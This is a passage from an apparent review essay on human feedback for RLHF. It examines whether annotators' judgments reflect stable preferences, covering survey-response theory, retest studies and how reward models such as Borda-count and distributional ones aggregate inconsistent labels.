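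Bansal and colleagues also studied how the feedback method affects the evaluation of trained systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while the one trained on scores raised it to only 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the two gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points. A developer deciding which kind of data to buy could therefore reach a different decision depending on the evaluation method.

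These results could reflect elicitation artifacts, non-attitudes, or settled preferences that differ from person to person. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have one group of annotators score two replies and later choose between them, while another group chooses both times. If the first group reversed its judgments no more often than the second, the change of method would not explain the reversals. If it reversed them more often, some of its answers would be artifacts.

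### A driving game with a known score

When people judge AI replies, nobody knows what the right judgment would have been, so it is hard to tell whether changing the question distorted their judgment or improved it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by giving participants the goal. They taught participants a simple game of driving a vehicle around a grid, and explained how many points each kind of object and terrain was worth. Participants practiced driving, then saw pairs of short drives and judged which was better.

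People who agree on how many points each outcome is worth can still compare two drives differently. Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 50. Two drives start from the same square, 10 moves from the goal. In the first, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for −1 point (−3 + 2). In the second, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing, for −3 points. The first drive is better if judged by the points earned so far, which the researchers call *partial return*.

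The other method measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, a shortfall the researchers call *regret*. The best total from the starting square is 50 − 10 = 40 points. After the first drive, the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 points, and its regret is 4. After the second, it can still finish with 40, so its regret is 0 and the second drive ranks higher.

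Either quantity can go into the logistic formula that reward models use. With partial return, the gap of 2 points predicts that people will choose the first drive about 88% of the time. With regret, the gap of 4 points in the other direction predicts that they will choose the second about 98% of the time. A developer who assumes the wrong method would misjudge what the judges value, even if every judge answered carefully.

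The researchers tried to move people towards one method or the other without changing the points. In one experiment, they displayed each drive's partial return or its regret next to it, but didn't tell anyone to use the number. There were 39 people in one group, 43 in the other, and 42 who saw no numbers. Both displays made people's judgments fit the corresponding formula significantly better. In another experiment, with 10 people per group, they taught participants to calculate one of the quantities and judge by it, which also worked for both quantities.

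The training carried over only partly to a new game about a spaceship. People who had learned to judge by points earned did so more than an untrained group, but people who had learned to judge by regret showed no such shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret, which is harder, tired them out. The untrained group was also already judging largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

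Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Three groups of nine people were each asked a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved judgments towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with an element of luck, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people towards the method it was designed to encourage. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved people towards regret instead.

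Of the four sets of experiments, this one gives the clearest case of an elicitation artifact. The goal stayed the same and people knew what it was, yet their answers changed with the display, the training and, to a lesser degree, the wording. Still, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is arguably a different question rather than a rewording of the old one. A person could truthfully answer it with the first drive and choose the second when asked about decision-making. An artifact appears only when a developer treats the answer to one question as the answer to the other.

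The plainest wording, "Which path do you prefer?", is also the vaguest because it leaves open whether to judge by results or by decisions. Even someone with a definite goal has to decide what the question means. An annotator asked which reply to the message about the diagnosis is "more helpful" has to do the same, and her goal may also be undecided. She could judge which reply does the user more good this evening, or which one shows better judgment about what to say at the start of a long conversation.

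Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these effects as useful. They propose that developers design forms and training so that people judge in the way the algorithm assumes. They describe judgments in RLHF as closer to survey answers than to observations of stable preferences. They could test their proposal in the game because they knew the points and could see how well a vehicle would drive after learning from the judgments. In most cases, steering people towards a formula and then learning with that formula led to near-perfect driving more often, but it failed in one case where they had trained people to judge by points earned. A developer who steers annotators' judgments about bad medical news has no such check. Even if the judgments fit the formula better, they may not match what anyone wants.

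The game also differs from annotation. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most RLHF for language models concerns single replies, where the differences between these methods largely disappear. Those differences would matter more for judging whole conversations or long tasks. The groups in the wording experiments were also tiny, and the statistical tests compared individual judgments, so one or two unusual people could account for a small difference. The researchers discarded the pairs that people marked "can't tell", which is reasonable in a study of how people apply a goal but removes the answers most likely to show that someone had no view.

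### Answering in order to teach

An annotator usually knows that her choices will train an AI, so she may choose the answer she wants the AI to learn from, even if it isn't the one she would want for herself. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested for something like this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

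In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of this. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected significantly more of the offers from $1 to $3. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more.

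These people may have rejected unfair offers only to get better offers from the AI later. In a second experiment, with about 335 people, the researchers told one group that the AI would face other participants but never them. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI, and about as many as people who expected to face the AI. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes another version in which nobody would ever face the trained AI, with much the same result.

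Participants sacrificed little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly selected round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher. They also did not tell participants how the AI would use their responses, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

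The change in behavior doesn't show that people's preferences changed, or that they formed new ones on the spot. A person who rejects $2 when nobody is learning from her gives up $2 and punishes one proposer. If an AI is learning from her, she also influences how it will treat people later. Someone with settled preferences about money and fairness could therefore accept in one situation and reject in the other without contradicting herself. The experiment shows that developers can't assume people behave the same way when training an AI as they would otherwise.

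The same distinction applies to the diagnosis message. An annotator may want the prognosis herself and still pick reply B because she thinks a chatbot that talks to millions of people should not open with survival figures. Her choice is then closer to voting for a rule than to reporting her taste. She may have believed in that rule for years, or she may have worked it out just then, which would make it a specification. Lauren Treiman gives an everyday example in Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with special care, but a car that had learned only from perfect driving could be more dangerous in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights.

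In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept playing as they had the first time, even after the researchers invited them back and told them that their responses would no longer train one. A purely strategic change should have stopped then, because there was nothing left to teach. According to Government Technology, people returned two or three days later, after a first session of only about five minutes. The effect also appeared when the researchers removed the webcam icon, which makes it less likely that people were behaving better because they felt watched.

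Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence as habit. By comparison, the students who chose between imaginary job offers mostly returned to their earlier views within fifteen minutes. A specification should last for days and guide later choices, as this change did, so some people may have settled on a standard of fairness while teaching the AI and then kept it. But they came back to the same game, where a habit and a standard would lead to the same behavior. A different game about fairness could help separate the two, because a standard would still apply there and a habit of rejecting $2 offers would not.

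It isn't clear that people were setting a rule. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the team had not asked participants about their motives. He thinks the mention of training may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) studied this in three more experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* This time, the AI was supposed to learn how to respond to proposals, and some participants expected to make proposals to it later. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible had good reason to accept every offer, however low, because accepting earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from her in the next session. People still rejected unfair offers.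 Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

The result is evidence against calculated self-interest. But the choices alone don't show that participants acted on intuition, because someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI should not put up with unfair treatment would also have rejected the low offers. Even a quick judgment can specify an end. Researchers could test whether these judgments did by telling participants what their rejections had taught the AI, including that it now turned down low offers from people who badly needed the money, and asking whether they wanted to keep it that way.

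## Whether people give the same judgment twice

Long before anyone trained a chatbot, political scientists tested whether people repeat their answers. Between 1956 and 1960, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart. They asked about issues such as foreign aid, school desegregation and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

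Philip Converse analyzed these answers in a 1964 essay and found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed that the public divides into two groups on such a question. One group has fixed opinions, and the other gives what he called non-attitudes, answering more or less at random to be polite.

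Suppose 6 people in 20 have firm opinions and the other 14 guess between two sides. All 6 repeat their answers, and about 7 of the guessers repeat theirs by luck, which gives the 13 that Converse found. In this example, more than half of the people who repeat themselves have no opinion.

His model fitted the question about housing and power almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, and he allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds. He also found that people who brought up an issue without prompting gave much steadier answers about it.

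### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. He estimated how much answers would vary just because the questions and answer categories were vague, and concluded that this vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data. A voter might have a stable view of foreign aid without being sure which answer matches it.

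The question "Which reply is more helpful?" is also vague, so on Achen's account a developer could get steadier judgments by wording it more precisely. But if the annotator hasn't decided what helping involves, she will find any question about helpfulness vague. A developer who instead asks which reply is more comforting will probably get steadier answers, but the developer will have decided for her that helping means comforting.

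Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They thought Converse's claim was too extreme for any but the most abstract issues, and that "measurement error" was mostly a name for variation that nobody had explained. Their own theory has three axioms:

1. Most people have opposing considerations on most issues, where a consideration is a reason for favoring one side.
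2. They answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently.

Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favor one side, and she answers based on whichever comes to mind first. Over many interviews, she will take that side 80% of the time. Any two of her answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), even though her considerations never change.

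Zaller and Feldman studied what people had in mind using a 1987 survey in which several hundred Americans chose answers and talked about the issues in two interviews a month apart. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned schools. Another person expressed similar considerations in both interviews, believing in individual effort but also in helping people who need it, yet she gave a conservative answer the first time and a liberal one the second.

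An annotator could be like either of these people. She might think only of comfort one day and only of information another, as the teacher did with schools and big government. Or she might have both in mind each time without having decided how to weigh them. Either way, she has not specified what she means by help.

People in the survey were more likely to repeat their answers when all their remarks, across both interviews, favored the same side. On job guarantees, 91% of those whose explanations after answering were entirely one-sided gave the same answer twice, compared with half of those whose explanations were evenly split (only seven people). But what someone said in a single interview hardly predicted whether she would repeat her answer. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. An annotator who gives a confident, one-sided reason for choosing reply B might likewise choose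 differently if asked again.

### One greeting, three scores

These ideas are hard to apply to AI feedback because people rarely judge the same output twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-repeats in two public datasets. They called a pair of judgments inconsistent if one person scored two closely similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before working on better ways to combine them.

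One dataset was PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in the other dataset, PluriHarms.

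They then looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
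| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's own words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues reason that no preference about such a greeting could explain scores of both 10 and 100. The neutral answer about West is different because it could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have seen it one way the first time and the other way the second.

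The sorting therefore depends on what the researchers think people could have preferences about. They classified one person's scores of 100 and 50 for a polite "You're welcome" as a non-attitude. They classified another pair of scores, also 100 and 50, as a constructed preference because the response gave cookbook advice to someone who had requested a short story. All 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks were. The researchers treat this pattern as evidence that their categories capture real distinctions, but they had used the type of content to assign the categories. The type of content also doesn't show whether a particular person has a preference, since someone might dislike stock greetings or have no view about Kanye West.

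The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how often people without preferences give matching scores by chance.

Some of the paired scores may have been given at the same time. From the second message of a PRISM conversation onward, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies from one model can easily be identical. Several of the examples involve messages that people are unlikely to type in two separate conversations, such as thanks to a chatbot for its investment advice, so those pairs of scores probably came from a single screen. If so, they may show carelessness or confusion about two identical texts, but not a change of view over time.

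The 19.9% figure has problems of its own. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 people may have been responding to a real difference. A check in the appendix, using the same similarity threshold, reports 43,933 similar pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ so much from the main ones.

A change in scores also doesn't necessarily change what a reward model learns. Someone might score two replies 80 and 70 one day and 60 and 50 the next, but the first reply scores higher both times. Kirk and colleagues expected some such noise, because putting a number on a reply takes more thought than choosing between two.

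### Similar requests and different scores

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Each person saw each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find seven pairs of requests with similar meanings. They considered three pairs equivalent, but thought one request was more harmful than the other in each of the remaining four.

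Their 35.7% rate includes all seven pairs, so it counts some people as inconsistent for noticing differences that the researchers also thought were real. For example, the researchers judged a question about what personal details a school keeps on its pupils to be more harmful than one about how it records grades, but people who rated the first question more than 15 points higher still counted as inconsistent. In the detailed results, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind.

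The detailed results also give a more useful figure. In 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%, people either rated equivalent requests more than 30 points apart or rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. The three equivalent pairs gave very different results:

| Equivalent requests | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
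| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, the averages almost match even though more than a fifth of the people gave the two versions very different scores. Some must have rated one version much higher while others did the opposite, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the averages.

People tended to give the same version of the reactor request the lower score. One person scored the two versions 100 and 0, a gap that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to technical wording. But the lower-rated version describes the goal as maximizing power output, which could sound like an engineering problem, while the other mentions ignoring alarms. Some people may have thought the requests had different purposes. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge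 that others might disagree.

The same doubt applies to people who rated the milder request higher. In one pair, both requests are about objects people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the writer wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. The researchers expected the addition to lower the score, but someone who thinks people add such phrases to get past a chatbot's safeguards could reasonably raise it. With only seven pairs, a few disputable readings greatly change the overall rate.

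### The harm verdicts that flip

The paper's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much that person's scores varied across random sets of requests.

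A person's scores can vary a lot by this measure even if she never changes her mind. Suppose five requests about privacy range from mild to serious. A strict annotator scores them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and a lenient one scores them 10, 30, 50, 75 and 100. Both might give the same scores a week later, but the lenient annotator's scores vary more. Dividing by each person's usual variation corrects for people who use more of the scale in general, but not for a lenient person whose scores vary most in the themes with the most serious requests.

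Annotators in the less variable half rated requests 13.2 points higher on average than those in the more variable half, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes judgments in a permissive direction. But permissive people may make larger distinctions among the requests in a theme, which could explain some of this difference.

To test whether this affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the less variable half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the more variable half changed it on 11. These total 28 (18.7%), so the published 18.6% probably combines the two. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would change about 11% of verdicts.

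Even that figure needs a comparison, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, and changing almost any member of a five-person panel can flip its verdict on such a request. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts flip for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing people by this measure would produce a better reward model.

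### Noise and inattention

Critics could accept that people are inconsistent and still say that better statistics can deal with it, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator in the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such methods exist, and that a developer can reasonably treat choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference. But they argue that different kinds of response need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the frame stays the same.

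That would be a good reason to separate the two if developers could tell them apart, but the 44 PRISM cases don't show how to do that without guessing what people could care about. The researchers also reply that ordinary noise would not push harm ratings in one direction. This reply depends on their measure of variation within themes, which may reflect stable differences between strict and lenient people.

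Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. Inattention is a simpler explanation, but this makes it unlikely that a few careless people caused most of the problem. They also found that none of the annotators' recorded traits, such as age, education or politics, predicted inconsistency well enough for screening.

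Their further point, that inconsistency varies with wording and content, is less convincing because attention varies with content too. An annotator who has scored dozens of replies is probably more likely to skim a stock greeting than a remark about an insurrection, and greetings and pleasantries account for 18 of the 44 cases. The researchers themselves attribute the high scores for replies that merely repeated the user's words to careless reading. Careless reading could also explain the scores of the person who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100.

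### Retests planned in advance

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance which items to repeat. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with moral choices that an AI might help make. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts about each, such as how many years of life the transplant would add and whether the patient had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices. Six came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts rearranged to make them harder to recognize.

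More than 1,400 people began the study, which had five sessions over up to two weeks. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and who may have been unusually conscientious. On average, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient than when the facts were more evenly divided.

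These percentages make people look steadier than they were, because whichever patient a person chose more often counted as her usual answer. Someone who tossed a coin at all six showings over three sessions would depart from her usual answer only about 34% of the time, so 20% is a lot by comparison.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, partly because it increases with the difficulty of the choice. But the logistic formula behind most reward models predicts the same pattern in people who have settled preferences and sometimes misreport them.

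Changes in the facts people relied on were more revealing. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models over time. People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest that these people might have been getting tired and focusing on whatever mattered most to them, or might have been working out what mattered by making the choices. The second explanation would fit specification. The researchers say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

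*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a much smaller retest with AI replies. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, where only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. They were judging as users, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. Three days later, ten of them compared the same replies again without seeing their earlier choices.

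People preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time (34 of 46). When they had called it "slightly better", they preferred it again 59% of the time (17 of 29). A second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the changes may have been small.

With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be below 60% or close to 80%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that people have settled preferences between replies whenever they judge for themselves. The overall rate matches the example of someone with 80% of her considerations on one side, but it would also fit a group in which about a third of people have firm preferences and the rest choose at random. A retest alone doesn't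 identify why a judgment changed. Smith and Stephenson point out in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* that survey researchers use the same design to estimate error and to measure real change.

The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments, 291 pairs, to build and test their reward model. This probably made their data more reliable. But if people tend to say "slightly better" when they haven't decided what they want from an answer, keeping only these pairs also removed many of the cases in which people were still deciding.

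### Disagreement between people

Developers more often measure whether annotators agree with each other, since that doesn't require asking anyone twice. But agreement between annotators doesn't show whether each would give the same judgment again. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose reply B and 40 choose reply A, so two picked at random will disagree about 48% of the time. This could happen if every annotator has a firm view, or if none does and each has a 60% chance of choosing B on any occasion. If developers ask all 100 again a month later, nobody will change their answer in the first case, but about 48 will in the second.

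Li and colleagues studied disagreement of this kind in PluriHarms. People disagreed most about requests of intermediate to fairly high harmfulness, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm cases. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat disagreement as just noise to average away.

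Random clicking wouldn't produce those patterns, so at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. But the traits Li and colleagues measured explain only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits are included. Most of the variation came from differences between the requests, which limits how high these figures could be. The remaining disagreement could come from differences in values that nobody measured, or from people who would have given another answer the next day. PluriHarms can't separate these possibilities, because each person rated each request only once.

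People can also disagree with each other while each is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. The first would always choose reply A to the message about the diagnosis and the second would always choose B, so a retest would show no inconsistency in either. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in such cases, which would work if the annotators had merely misunderstood it. But if each had decided what helping someone on that day involves, clarifying the question would mean taking one side of a real disagreement.

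Agreement between people also doesn't show that their views are stable. In a Cold War survey that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers had already asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Each version of the survey produced a large majority, but for opposite answers. Annotators could similarly agree because they all see the same instructions and layout.

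A developer can measure how often annotators contradict themselves, as well as each other, by showing them some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. If annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own choices, asking each of them again won't remove the disagreement. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement isn't evidence that they have different values.

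## What a reward model learns from judgments formed on the spot

Suppose the annotators comparing replies A and B sometimes think of help as information and sometimes as comfort, and have never decided between the two. When they have information in mind, A scores 2 points higher than B and they choose it about 88% of the time. With comfort in mind, A scores 2 points lower and they choose it about 12% of the time. Which idea comes to mind depends on the labeling form, such as its wording or the items just before.

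### One score for two frames

If the form brings information to mind in 70% of judgments, the share of annotators who choose A is

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

To predict that A wins 65.2% of the time, the reward model must score A above B by ln(0.652/0.348), or about 0.63. If the developer redesigns the form and the new version brings information to mind in only 30% of judgments, A wins 34.8% of the time and the gap becomes −0.63. The reward model now ranks B above A, although every annotator has the same ends as before and would still make the same judgment as before in each frame.

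The learned gap doesn't match anyone's judgment. The gap in each frame is 2 points, in one direction or the other. The learned gap also differs from the weighted average of those gaps, which is 0.8 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2).

The last stage of training can turn a small gap between scores into a large change in behavior. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ideal training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the original model wrote A and B equally often. In the cases where the trained model writes one of the two, it writes A 65% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 5. After the redesign, with β = 5, it would write B 96% of the time instead. Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, so one message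 about a diagnosis wouldn't have this much influence, but a form usually affects many similar messages in the same way.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Their examples include who the annotator is, which instructions she followed and what day of the week it was. A frame counts too if nothing in the prompt or the replies reveals it.

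They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks replies by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another reply from the pool. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

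1. Training has finished when changing any reply's score would no longer lower the average penalty. For each reply y, this happens when the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other replies z equals the share of comparisons that y actually wins.
2. That share is y's Borda count.
3. The average in step 1 goes up whenever r(y) goes up. So a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only two replies, each reply's Borda count is the share of people who choose it. Adding a third reply can change the ranking of the other two. Suppose reply C is only "I'm so sorry." Suppose also that the form brings information to mind in 60% of judgments and comfort in the rest, and that annotators now follow the frame every time. They rank the replies A, B, C when they have information in mind and B, C, A when they have comfort in mind.

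| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the formula to these choices puts B about 0.3 points above A, even though people choose A over B 60% of the time. Without C in the pool, A would be 0.4 points ahead. So the ranking of A and B can depend on whether the language model also wrote a poor consoling reply. Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar problem with near-duplicates. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, and each version can change the scores of the others. One remedy gives less weight to replies with many close neighbors, but the developer then has to decide which replies count as close.

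The Borda count favors replies that do fairly well in every frame over replies that are best in one frame and worst in another. A developer might want that if the frames are accidents. But each frame still counts in proportion to how often the form prompted it, and that proportion is not evidence of what people want from a chatbot.

How developers process the labels also matters. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A would then rank first in the example because it beats both of the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another result, that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

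None of these rules measures how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The comparisons show that most users prefer other content, but they don't show that the information is only a small nuisance to those users and very valuable to the rest.

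The same can happen with frames. If A leads by 1 point in 70% of judgments and trails by 3 points in the other 30%, people choose it 52.6% of the time, so the reward model puts A slightly ahead even though A trails by 0.2 points on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons. The usual method does recover it if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. Lapses of attention might add such noise, but a frame that raises A's score while lowering B's does not.

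*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that repetition can solve the problem in principle. If one person compares the same two options many times in the same context, the share of times she picks each one reveals the gap between her scores for them, and researchers can average those gaps across people. To detect a difference in average score one tenth as large, a naive method needs about 100 times as many repeats per person, while the best methods need only a fixed number more.

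Few datasets contain even that many. In January 2024, the comparison site now called Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The proof also assumes that each answer is a fresh draw from a fixed set of probabilities. An annotator who remembers her last answer, or who made up her mind while giving it, will repeat it, so asking her ten more times won't reveal how large the gap was.

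### Reward models that allow for context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the reply. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which pairs were which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than from hidden context. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments alone, but 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the mixture.

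A developer can use the distributions cautiously by judging each reply by the low end of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts that people had written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases. A cautious version did so in 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. For the message about the diagnosis, this method would give low scores to both A and B, because each does badly in one of the frames. A reply that consoles the user and also offers the figures would score higher, if the language model wrote one.

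A wide distribution could come from annotators who disagree with each other or from annotators who each waver, and the distribution alone can't show which. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people's scores differ unless the data include information about the annotators. Without that information, the estimated spread depends partly on the shape of distribution the developer assumed.

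Other methods try to infer which context applies. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) train several reward models together with a router that sets each model's weight from the prompt. They prove that if groups of people score replies differently, a single score leaves an error that no amount of data or computing power removes. In the two-frame example, a reward model given the frame could reduce its average penalty to about 0.37, but a single score can't get below 0.65.

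Using several reward models doesn't help with this pair unless the router can identify which frame applied. The router might learn from the prompts that people who ask about survival rates want information, but it could not learn that an annotator had just rated fifty items about tone, because the prompt doesn't include that information.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate a person's preference from how much each feature matters at the moment, which resembles the psychologists' theory that people's weights depend on the question. In their example, a robot ignores a stove until it gets hot. The owner has always put safety before speed, but the heat makes distance from the stove matter more. In tests with simulated users, their method learned equally accurate scores from a tenth as many comparisons as other methods. Unlike the hot stove, though, fifty items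 about tone are not a good reason for an annotator to care more about comfort. A developer who used the method on annotators would have to record the annotators' frames and then decide which ones should count.

A method can also infer a standard from a few examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this with a new person's scores, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adjusts a reward model using example judgments that share a criterion. If an annotator has decided what helping frightened people involves, such a method could apply her decision to messages she never saw. But both methods assume that there is a standard behind the examples, so they would also infer one from ten judgments she made under a temporary framing.

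### What asking again can reveal

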